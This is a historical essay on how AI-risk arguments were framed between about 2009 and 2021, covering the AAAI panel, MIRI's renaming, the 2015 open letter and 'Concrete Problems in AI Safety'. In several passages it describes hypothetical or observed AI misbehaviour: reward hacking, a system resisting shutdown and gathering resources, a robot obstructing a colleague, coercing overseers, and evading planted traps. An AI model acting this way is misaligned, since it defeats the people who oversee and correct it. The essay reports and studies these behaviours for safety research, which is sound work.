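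Their proposed solution was *Friendly AI*, an AI with benevolent motives that stay the same as it rewrites itself. Nobody can prove that Deep Blue will beat a particular opponent, but someone inspecting the program might establish that it is searching for winning positions. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for a similar guarantee about an AI's goals. They thought an AI would keep most goals once it had them, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. The difficulty was choosing the goals. Human values are too complicated to write down as a list, and an AI given the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The AI might therefore have to learn from people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster.

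The authors concluded from this argument that AI could cause human extinction, and they did not soften that claim, but they were much more careful about dates. They wrote that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, so they could not be confident that it would arrive in the next few decades. They raised the failed optimism of the 1956 Dartmouth conference themselves and answered that past underestimates of the difficulty "do not guarantee that AI will never succeed". Researchers now had better algorithms, faster hardware, enormous datasets and more money, so it seemed best to the authors to allow for AI in the medium term.

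They also expected readers to suspect them of science fiction. They dismissed the robot rebellion as a fantasy in which machines resent their low status, and said they wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". They framed their work this way to gain credibility, but the framing also reflected what they believed about dates and motives. They were still making one of the most extreme claims anyone has made about a technology.

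### The AAAI panel

By then the profession had given its own opinion. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. They were prominent researchers, among them Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun, Margaret Boden, Andrew Ng and David Waltz, one of the few experts who had published a forecast of human-level AI during the quiet decades. Neither Goertzel nor anyone from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute was on the list.

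The members talked by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published their findings that August in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They liked the association with the 1975 meeting but said the situations were very different. The biologists had faced fast, recent advances and had paused some of their research. AI's progress had been "relatively graceful", and its own scientists called it "somewhat disappointing in its pace, given hopes and expectations over the years".

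The first of the panel's three subgroups, on "pace, concerns, control", examined the fears of the public and of science fiction. It reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and attempts to devise rules of behaviour for autonomous systems, some of them similar to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control. They saw hopes of utopia, such as Kurzweil's, and fears of catastrophe as the same mistake. In their view, futurists and the public dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI.

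The second subgroup, on shorter-term problems, recommended more research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and on smooth transfers of control between machines and people. It also worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about individuals over a long period and then secretly acted against them. The third subgroup, on law and ethics, considered who is liable when an autonomous system makes a damaging mistake, what happens when AI advises on medical treatment or the targeting of weapons, and how people respond to machines that display feelings they don't have.

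IJCAI, the profession's main conference, described the study slightly differently in its programme note for a July session where several members presented highlights. According to the note, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), one subgroup studied "the nature and timing of disruptive advances". The August report instead lists a subgroup on shorter-term challenges. The difference may only be loose wording in the programme, but the published findings do not estimate when any disruptive advance might come.

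#### Verification and reassurance

The first subgroup made two recommendations that point in different directions. One was for more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", so as to minimise unexpected outcomes. This treated AI risk as an engineering problem seven years before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did so with its example of a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. The panel's members were sceptical about superintelligence themselves, so neither fear of it nor a need to persuade sceptics led them to this framing. A researcher who later described AI risk as a problem of reliability may have borrowed the profession's language to gain a hearing, or may simply have agreed with the panel that this work was useful.

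Some members also wanted technical research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to estimate how likely its various kinds were.

The subgroup's other recommendation was to tell people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists were comfortable. It wanted to educate the public about how AI could improve life and to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Waldrop had urged AI researchers in 1984 to get ahead of the public's fears, and the subgroup was belatedly trying to do so, though it emphasized reassurance more than he had asked. Some members thought non-experts had begun to feel a sense of urgency, and the chairs cited as an example Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

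Horvitz and Selman mention neither AI winters nor funding, so the winters may not explain all this. Their remark about disappointing progress shows that the memory of high hopes affected how urgent the subject seemed to them. They were inferring the future from the past, which was reasonable in 2009. The advice about outreach is closer to concern for the field's image, because it involves correcting exaggerated fears while promoting the benefits of AI.

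The press conveyed little of this reassurance. On 25 July 2009, before the interim report came out, the *New York Times* covered the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Two days later, *New Scientist* asked what was the worst that could happen. Readers who saw only the headlines would have thought the profession shared the fears it was trying to calm.

#### The missing argument

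People who took the warnings seriously were slow to notice the report. When one of them posted extracts on a discussion site popular with the Singularity Institute's supporters, the complaint was that the panel had published nothing to justify its confidence. This was largely fair, because the subgroup recommended "sharing the rationale" for scientists' comfort, but Horvitz and Selman left it out of their summary. The remark about disappointing progress comes closest to a rationale. It gives some reason to think that powerful AI was far away, but no reason to think that people could control it when it came, and the institute's main point was about control.

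The chairs described their document as an interim summary, with a final report to follow, so readers could not expect full arguments from it. Even so, the two sides had hardly engaged with each other. The institute's 2010 paper doesn't cite the panel, and the panel's summary mentions Kurzweil but not Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

### Selman's account of the change in mood

In undated slides, Selman recalled that warnings from outside AI had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He describes a change of sentiment "5 years later", counting from the 2008–09 panel, so the talk dates from about 2014 or soon after. He was therefore recalling this after he had become more receptive to the warnings, and the 2009 report does not use the word "over-hyped".

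According to Selman, the panel had thought that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on methods for reasoning and planning that assumed someone would supply the perception. Selman said Thrun's 2005 self-driving car had driven around "blind". Once perception systems worked, the older methods could use their output. He admitted that the profession had not predicted this progress, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks before they succeeded.

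None of the reasons he lists involves better presentation by the people giving the warnings. If he is right, the institute's careful wording mattered less to AI researchers than seeing their own field speed up. But he was explaining a whole profession's mood from memory, and people who change their minds tend to credit evidence rather than persuasion.

Selman's remedy barely changed. He suggested safeguards to keep an AI system within acceptable limits, perhaps provable constraints on its behaviour or separate modules that monitor it as it runs. He named system verification as the underlying research problem, as the panel he chaired had in 2009. But he also put "Friendly AI by design" on a slide and credited it to the textbook author Stuart Russell, through whom the Singularity Institute's term had reached him.

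### Changing the institute's language and name

The panel often mentioned the singularity and catastrophe together, which shows why the institute's vocabulary was a problem. "Technological singularity" could mean steadily accelerating technology, a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, or the intelligence explosion. Anyone who used the term risked having to defend Kurzweil's forecasts as well. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues preferred "intelligence explosion" and mentioned "singularity" as a name that later writers had given it. They still called their annual conference the Singularity Summit, however.

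Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the institute, made the distinction explicit in a 2011 chapter for an academic book. They explained that the singularity had become associated with too many claims and that they would discuss only the intelligence explosion. They also promised not to tell detailed stories about the future or assume that computing power would keep growing at its past rate.

They posted drafts online and asked readers for criticism, so some of the editing is public. The chapter opened with the claim that humans may create human-level AI "in this century". One reader objected that this said very little and suggested adding that many experts believed it. The same reader wanted "the singularity is of great practical interest" changed to "would be", because "is" assumed that the event would happen. Another asked for an academic source in place of an essay by Yudkowsky. Many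 of the other corrections concerned grammar or fact, and the two readers were not professional AI researchers. But they clearly expected the chapter to face hostile scrutiny, and most of their changes of tone made its claims more modest.

The authors argued that there was a significant probability of human-level AI within a hundred years. They gave a range as wide as "this century" because they thought that both expert judgment and intuition were poor guides to long-term technological change. But they argued that people still had to make estimates despite the uncertainty, because the best choice in decisions such as how much to save for retirement depends partly on what people expect from AI.

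The institute changed its name in January 2013. MIRI (2013) first explained that Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had helped to launch, had bought the Singularity Summit the month before, and that the institute had agreed to change its name to prevent confusion. It chose the new name after market research. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that its activities might change. The institute modelled its name on the very general names of university laboratories. It added that the short form, MIRI, was easy to spell and suited its growing emphasis on technical research.

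These reasons support part of the hypothesis about credibility. The institute wanted researchers to feel comfortable working there, and it consulted them about the name. But it did not mention hype or AI winters, and it might have kept the old name longer if Singularity University had not bought the conference. Supporters were blunter in comments on the announcement. One said that "singularity" sounded pseudoscientific, and another complained that people who heard the institute's name immediately thought of Kurzweil. A third thought that both halves of the original full name, Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, were liabilities, because "artificial intelligence" had been taboo in leading technology circles since 1992. That comment connects the name to AI's lost reputation, but its writer was not explaining the institute's decision.

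Along with the new name, MIRI's new website described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser's years as director with greater professionalism and better relations with AI researchers. In 2013 the institute's stated mission was still to ensure that "smarter-than-human intelligence" benefits society. A later version, quoted in EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, is to create formal methods for designing and analysing general-purpose AI so that such systems will be safer and more reliable. An engineer could read the later version without connecting it to an intelligence explosion.

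In October 2013 Muehlhauser told Goertzel that the term "Friendly AI" seemed suboptimal, although he disliked "Safe AI" and "Good AI" even more. Goertzel agreed that it was unlikely to catch on with researchers or the media and said he often leaned towards "beneficial", a word that the organisers of the 2015 open letter also chose. He suggested a conference with a different name, open to people who did not share MIRI's assumptions. He also thought MIRI defined its problem too narrowly, as how to make the first self-improving machines friendly. This excluded researchers who worried about AI but did not expect the danger to come from self-improvement.

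Goertzel doubted that a new label would be enough. The term AGI had spread quickly because many researchers were already interested in it and only needed permission to say so. He asked whether a similar group wanted to work on Friendly AI but kept quiet because of the stigma. If not, he thought building a field would be much harder. He added that it would help if some famous researchers put their reputations behind the idea.

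## Risk restated as an engineering problem, 2014 to 2016

The famous names Goertzel had mentioned appeared within about a year, but at first most of them came from outside AI. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave similar warnings.

The blogger Scott Alexander called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "unabashedly a weird book" in *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post comparing it with a later book by Stuart Russell. Bostrom asked what would happen if an AI destroyed humanity so that nobody could switch it off, froze everyone because that wouldn't count as killing them, or converted the whole Earth into computing hardware.

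Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so becoming more intelligent doesn't give a machine better goals. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell used the example of a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver. A machine with a badly chosen goal would pursue that goal more effectively as it improved.

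### The backlash

Many AI researchers understood warnings about AI as a prediction that machines would turn evil. Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in February 2015. In an interview available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared working on evil AI to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He accepted that colonists on Mars might one day be dying of pollution, and that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. But he saw no realistic path from the software he worked on to evil AI, and he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. A year later, he told a conference that he had no objection to people starting committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it" (Fortune, 2016).

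Ng's talk of evil and sentience missed Bostrom's point, since a machine with the wrong goal can be dangerous without either. Russell also thought the comparison with Mars was false, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng's complaint that he couldn't work on the problem productively was harder to dismiss, because in 2015 even a machine-learning researcher who fully agreed with *Superintelligence* might not have known what experiment to run.

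Ng also complained that hype about evil AI was whitewashing a more serious problem, AI's effect on society, according to Stanford's *Andrew Ng*. In a 2015 interview, he had said he worried more about jobs. People who warned about AI had reason to fear this complaint, and it came from one of the most prominent researchers in the field. But Ng accused them of distracting the public and did not mention AI winters.

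In September 2016 the profession gave a longer answer in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, usually called the AI100 report. It was the first report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Stanford had launched two years earlier, on the model of the AAAI panel, to review the state of AI every five years for at least a century. Its seventeen-member panel included the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had accused Musk and Hawking of something close to Luddism. The panel dismissed the frightening machines of films and novels as fiction, and wrote that no "race of superhuman robots" was in prospect "or probably even possible".

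Russell was astonished because, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before said in public that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. It was as if leading cancer biologists had announced that they had always known there would never be a cure. He pointed out that the panel gave no argument for the claim, and he suspected that the main reason for it was "tribalism", an instinct to "circle the wagons" against what looked like attacks on AI. He thought this was an odd way to defend a field, since it amounted to promising that the field would never reach its goal.

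Russell read the sentence in its strongest sense. The panel may have meant only robots like those in films, and its members were more careful elsewhere. They found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat", and they thought machines with their own long-term goals were unlikely "in the near future". Their study covered life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so they did not need to decide what was possible after that. But they did write "probably even possible", and Russell was right that nothing in the report supports that claim.

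His explanation is a guess about other people's motives, but what the panel wrote gives it some support. Its members were openly worried about what frightening talk would do to their field. They warned that if society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", it would make missteps that slowed AI down or drove it underground, which would hinder work on safety too. They also said that inappropriate regulation would be "a tragic mistake".

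The AI100 panel was afraid of people who thought AI could do too much. This differed from the older fear of another AI winter like those of the 1970s and 1980s, when sponsors abandoned the field because it did less than researchers had promised. The panel's members were confident about the field's record and wrote that much of AI's early promise "has been redeemed" since the turn of the millennium.

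### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

In January 2015, before Ng made his remark, the new Future of Life Institute had tried to bring the two sides together. The institute, which counted the physicist Max Tegmark among its leaders, invited AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet each other and experts in economics, law and ethics. The institute's *AI conference* (2015) describes the goal as finding research directions that would maximise the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls". To keep the discussion candid, the organisers excluded the press and ruled that nobody could share a participant's statements without permission. They evidently thought some people would speak less freely in public, though most of the speakers later posted their talks.

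On 11 January, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which is only a few paragraphs long (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The signatories recommended more research on making increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial", and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "risk", "danger", "superintelligence" and "general intelligence" do not appear, and the only reference to harm is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

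A very wide range of people could therefore sign the letter. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking and Musk signed, as did LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and both chairs of the AAAI panel. So did Etzioni and three others who later joined him on the AI100 panel, Erik Brynjolfsson, Kevin Leyton-Brown and David Parkes. These four could put their names to both the letter and the AI100 report without contradicting themselves, because the letter did not commit them to believing that superhuman AI was possible.

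The drafters were less restrained about benefits. They wrote that AI might magnify human intelligence so much that the end of disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". If they had mainly feared another AI winter, they would have had good reason to cut that sentence, because the field had lost funding over grand promises rather than grand warnings. Their decision to keep it but leave out catastrophe suggests that they worried more about seeming hostile to AI than about seeming to exaggerate, although the wording alone can't settle their motives.

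#### The research priorities

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), a longer document that accompanied the letter, appeared in the profession's *AI Magazine*. It begins with short-term subjects such as unemployment, the liability of car makers, autonomous weapons and privacy, then divides the technical work into four kinds. Verification is about whether engineers built the system right, and validity is about whether they built the right system. Security is about keeping outsiders from manipulating the system, and control is about whether people can still correct it once it is running.

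Their example of a failure of validity was a robot vacuum cleaner. If its designers tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. They should have asked for a clean floor. The example was in the 2010 edition of Russell's textbook, so he hadn't invented it to make Bostrom's book sound milder.

The article turns to long-term research about halfway through and reuses its four headings. Russell and colleagues described general intelligence, without using the term, as the goal of building systems that learn "with humanlike breadth" and surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They justified the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely.

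Russell and colleagues were frank about what could go wrong. A system that picks the best actions for completing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because then it could not finish. It also has a reason to gather resources, since they help with almost any task. Russell and colleagues credit these arguments to Bostrom, but they name superintelligent machines and the intelligence explosion only near the end of the article, and mostly in quotations. One quotation comes from the AAAI panel. Another comes from a 2014 outline of the Stanford study, in which Eric Horvitz asked whether a "dangerous superintelligence" could arise and what research would help to prevent it. Quoting Horvitz let them raise the subject in the words of a former AAAI president. In 2016, the first panel of Horvitz's study dismissed superhuman robots in a sentence.

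In their conclusion, Russell and colleagues reported that critics had called their research agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". They were answering this accusation by the end of 2015, which makes it more likely that worry about seeming disloyal to the field had influenced the wording of the letter. The accusation is also consistent with Krueger's guess that the lack of urgency was deliberate.

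### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Amodei came to the subject through speech recognition, which he had worked on at Baidu. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could be perfect for Americans and terrible for a British or Indian speaker. While he was at Google, the company had to apologise after its photo software labelled a black person as a gorilla. Most of the people in the training photographs were white, and the software gave no warning that the image was unfamiliar. Amodei wanted general principles for preventing such failures, so that engineers would not have to fix them one by one.

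Amodei said on Conn's podcast in August 2016 that he had found useful research on several parts of the problem, but that it was scattered and often old. He and his co-authors therefore meant "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to review that research and set an agenda for more. The paper defined an accident as unintended harm from poor design. This definition did not mention evil machines, and it excluded deliberate misuse, which the paper listed as a separate subject. The paper sorted accidents by where the mistake occurs.

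The designer may have chosen the wrong objective function, the formula that scores how well the system is doing. This can lead to *negative side effects*, as when the robot breaks a vase that the formula doesn't mention. It can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which the system gets a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up might make new ones. Engineers had already seen real cases. In one, they used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, and it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. OpenAI later trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program steered the boat in circles through a lagoon full of targets and didn't finish the race.

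Sometimes designers would recognise good behaviour if they saw it but can't practically check for it often enough, a problem the paper calls *scalable oversight*. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. It could ask about every object it found, but people wouldn't want a robot that interrupted them so often. If it relies on a sign of success that is easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, it may learn to sweep dirt under the rug.

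A system with the right objective can still do harm because it hasn't learned enough. *Safe exploration* is the problem of trying new things without causing a disaster. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *Distributional shift* occurs when a system faces conditions that differ from its training data, as Amodei's speech systems did. A robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap.

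Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments for each problem. To study side effects, for instance, researchers could simulate a room where a program had to move a block past many vases, and rearrange the vases each time so that the program couldn't memorise a safe path. For oversight, they could reveal the score in only a tenth of the practice rounds and see whether the program learned almost as quickly. Ng had said he didn't know how to work on AI risk productively, but a doctoral student could begin these experiments right away.

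### Penalising change

The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment.

The robot loses points in proportion to d(s_i, s_0), which measures how much the room's present state, s_i, differs from its starting state, s_0. In an example with invented numbers, the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for the extra time it takes to go around the vase. Without a penalty for changing the room, it scores 10 by going straight through the vase and 9 by going around, so it breaks the vase. If it also loses 2 points for each object that is no longer as it was at the start, going straight through scores 10 − 4 = 6, because both the box and the vase have changed, and going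 around scores 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, because only the box has. The robot therefore goes around the vase, even though the designer never mentioned vases.

Then a colleague comes in and takes a mug from a desk. One more object differs from s_0, so the robot's score falls from 7 to 5 because of something it didn't do. If it can stop the colleague by giving up 1 point, it will end up with 6, so it has a reason to try. The penalty gives it the same reason to prevent any other change, including people opening windows and plants growing.

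A better method is to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had followed a passive policy, such as standing still. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this policy π_null. The penalty depends on the distance between the state the robot produces and the state π_null would have produced. If the robot lets the colleague take the mug, it loses nothing, because the mug would have been taken anyway. If it stops the colleague, it loses 2 points, because the mug is still on the desk when it would otherwise be gone. It still loses 2 points for breaking the vase.

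This removes the incentive to prevent all change, but doing nothing is not always safe. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going. Designers could instead compare its behaviour with a policy they know to be safe, but they would need to have such a policy already.

The result also depends on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan counts as constant change if d records the position of its blades, but not if d records only that the fan is on. Someone has to decide which differences matter, which is close to the original problem of listing everything people care about. Distance also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If the colleague knocks the vase off its table, the robot loses 2 points for catching it, because the vase would otherwise have broken.

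Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to spill any. One existing measure of influence counts how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about. But a button that cuts off power to a million houses scores very low on that measure, because it has only two positions. A robot penalised for influence might also smash a vase to remove its option of smashing it later. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presented all these ideas as starting points and did not claim to have solved the problem.

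### What became of Bostrom's argument

Yudkowsky and Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The goal gives no value to forests or people, so the AI will destroy them if doing so yields even a few more paperclips. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the same reasoning in its example of a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective covering one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference" to everything else. They cited Bostrom's book for the extreme version, a misspecified objective in a superintelligent machine.

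The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" preserves Bostrom's explanation of why a machine without malice could do harm, but not his reason for thinking that people might be unable to stop it. When the robot breaks a vase, its designer notices, changes the objective and replaces the vase. Amodei and colleagues said that designers of simple systems can often correct such mistakes during development. Bostrom's paperclip maker would foresee the correction and try to prevent it, because it would make fewer paperclips if it were switched off. Trial and error could fix the office robot, but people might be unable to correct even the first serious error in Bostrom's machine.

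"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does mention more serious risks. It notes in parentheses that getting an AI to accept being shut down is "an interesting problem in its own right", and says that a system whose reward depends on a human might have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. It also suggests planting deliberate weaknesses to catch a system that cheats, and adds that a capable enough system might recognise the trap and avoid it while doing subtler damage. But these remarks are scattered through technical passages, whereas the example of a robot knocking over a vase appears near the beginning and is easy to remember.

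Restating risk this way also made it sound somewhat less urgent. Olah described the five problems in the announcement as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says only that the risk of larger accidents is "more difficult to gauge" than that of small ones. In 2017 Amodei accepted that very powerful systems would almost certainly have their own problems, which the list left out. He doubted that anyone could identify them yet and preferred to start with problems researchers could already study.

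### How people received the paper

Amodei said on Conn's podcast that the response to the paper had been more positive than he expected, and recalled headlines such as "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". People who worried about the long term were also pleased, even though the paper focused on nearer-term problems. He hadn't met anyone who thought nobody should work on accidents, although colleagues disagreed about whether fairness or the economy mattered more.

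Etzioni's response especially struck Amodei. Etzioni had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had mainly objected to the vagueness of long-term warnings, because they couldn't see how anyone would work on them. Ng had the same complaint, which supports Amodei's case for concrete problems. But Etzioni approved of the people as well as the questions. Authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley were much harder to dismiss than a philosopher, and sceptics might have been less welcoming if the same paper had come from a less eminent group.

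The paper doesn't seem to have changed what the sceptics believed about superintelligence. The AI100 report, which Etzioni co-wrote, came out within weeks of Amodei's interview. In 2023 Ng still called the threat of human extinction from AI overblown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). A researcher could welcome work on accidents while thinking Bostrom's scenario absurd, just as Etzioni could sign the 2015 letter despite his scepticism.

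The engineering framing also made some people doubt that safety research was relevant to AGI. Amodei said in 2017 that most of his colleagues at OpenAI thought safety was worth considering, but many were unsure whether anyone could work on it yet. When he showed them concrete research, some were persuaded. Others said it was ordinary machine learning and they couldn't see the connection to AGI.

### Why the authors chose this framing

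In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues objected to extreme scenarios because they can lead to discussions "that lack precision". They cited critics in support, including the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had written a response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Anyone could accept this objection, whatever they believed about superintelligence.

In August 2016, Amodei added an argument based on testing. He said he had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but that researchers should "for now" keep to the kinds of system people were actually building, so that they would be better prepared if stranger scenarios arose. He did not deny that "we may face these extreme scenarios eventually", and he was glad that somebody was thinking about them. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* records him telling Kaufman in 2017 that safety research ought to be valuable even to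 someone who didn't care about the long term, because that would keep it grounded.

Amodei's experience makes these reasons believable, because he had watched speech recognisers fail before he wrote about robots. For him the engineering examples were more than a way to make Bostrom's argument sound respectable. Alexander considered whether Russell had a special talent for making superintelligence sound normal, then suggested that Russell might just be retracing how he had come to worry about it, and the same could be true of Amodei.

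However, in his 2017 interview with Wiblin he also said that machine-learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators. Even those who knew better worried that talk of safety would "feed into fears" of that kind. He called this "a silly state of affairs" and wanted to show that research on reliability needn't encourage such fears, even if it ultimately pointed towards AGI. He thought safety researchers shouldn't go around "with every other word we say being AGI", and immediately added the scientific reason that nobody could study AGI directly because nobody could build one.

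This is the strongest kind of evidence, because an author is explaining his own choice of words and gives his audience's fears as part of the reason. It agrees with Olah's later recollection of building support for the paper, and strengthens the case that the paper was partly meant to gain credibility. Amodei also spoke of an "explicit strategy" of connecting short-term and long-term problems. That phrase is weaker evidence about public relations than it sounds, because he mainly meant a way of doing research, in which people develop methods on weak systems and update them as the systems grow stronger.

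When Amodei explained the paper, he described a fear of lurid stories about killer machines and did not mention lost funding or AI winters. Money was plentiful at the time, and OpenAI, which he joined in 2016, had a billion dollars at its disposal. Researchers could still have had the winters in mind, since McDermott's panel had met in the middle of a boom, and one of Anthropic's co-founders later blamed the winters for the profession's timidity. But Amodei's remark doesn't show that the winters influenced the paper.

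The audience seems to have affected how much Amodei said about the worst outcomes. In his 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he could see no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity, if it was powerful enough and people handled safety badly enough. He thought this was far from the most likely outcome and compared his work to installing a fire alarm. 80,000 Hours had published guides to shaping advanced AI, so its listeners were used to the subject. The paper he had written a year earlier for machine-learning researchers contains no statement that direct.

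## Arguing for safety work without giving a date, 2012 to 2021

Researchers did not need to say when AGI would arrive to study how a cleaning robot breaks a vase, but people who wanted to prepare for AGI had to answer Ng's objection that it was too far away to worry about. Many of them argued that the work should start whatever the date, because a forecast would have been weak support for their case after decades of failed predictions.

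The argument has modest premises: AGI may come this century, though nobody can say when; nobody yet knows how to control it; and finding out may take decades. The conclusion is that some people should start working on the problem now. A reader could accept all of this and still think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2150 than in 2050.

### Russell's asteroid

The best-known version of this argument is in Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, where he asked what people would do if they detected a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He answered that they would start a worldwide emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. When to start worrying therefore depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives.

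The asteroid comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a distant problem can always wait. But astronomers would know that the asteroid was coming and when. They would also know roughly what an asteroid is, whereas researchers in 2019 had to guess what kind of system AGI would be. The comparison doesn't answer Ng's other complaint, that he couldn't see how to work on the problem productively.

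Arguing for safety work without giving a date also leaves open how much work to do. An asteroid would justify an emergency project, but Russell ended his chapter on the debate by asking for much less, quoting a passage by Scott Alexander that Slate Star Codex reproduces. Alexander wrote that "skeptics" and "believers" both think nobody should panic or ban AI research and a couple of bright people should start on preliminary aspects of the problem, and that they differ only in which point they emphasize. The argument could win over opponents partly because they had to concede so little. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of Russell's book, Dihal (2020) counted herself among the sceptics and agreed that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence. She thought the emphasis should fall on "a few", because too many people were already writing about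 it and neglecting problems such as algorithmic injustice.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving within 10 years, a 30 percent chance 10 to 30 years from now, and a 60 percent chance later, with the chance spread evenly within each period. Suppose also that preparation takes 20 years.

If people start now, they finish in year 20, and the chance that AGI arrives before then is 25 percent. That is 10 percent for the first 10 years plus 15 percent for the next 10, which is half of the 30 percent for years 10 to 30. If they wait ten years, they finish in year 30, and the chance of being too late rises to 40 percent.

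Someone else might think AGI is probably close and put the chances for the same periods at 60, 30 and 10 percent. The table compares the two sets of beliefs.

| | AGI probably late (10/30/60) | AGI probably soon (60/30/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years of preparation, starting now: chance of being too late | 25% | 75% |
| 20 years of preparation, starting in ten years: chance of being too late | 40% | 90% |
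| 25-year research programme, starting now: chance of finishing in time | 67.5% | 17.5% |
| 5-year project, starting now: chance of finishing in time | 95% | 70% |

In both columns, waiting ten years adds 15 percentage points to the chance of being too late, so two people who disagree about dates can still agree to start today.

They can't agree so easily on what to do. Suppose the 25-year programme would remove all of the danger if it finished in time, and the 5-year project would remove half. If AGI is probably late, the long programme removes 67.5 percent of the danger on average and the short project 47.5 percent. If AGI is probably soon, the long programme removes only 17.5 percent and the short project 35 percent. A student who chooses the long programme is relying on AGI arriving late, even if she has never named a date.

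The example assumes that unfinished research is worthless. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* makes a milder version of this assumption, that AI powerful enough to transform civilisation would probably disrupt any plan that hadn't yet produced results. Nesov (2025) disagrees in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that AI systems might later complete a half-finished research programme. That would make the long programme look better in the right-hand column.

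Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Bostrom's institute, gave two reasons in a 2015 paper for favoring early dates for AGI when choosing research, even when later ones are more likely. People have a better idea of what will be useful soon. And if AGI comes late, many others will have had time to work on the problem, so an extra year of one person's work will add less. This way of choosing research under uncertainty still requires somebody to put rough probabilities on the dates.

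### Why people distrusted forecasts

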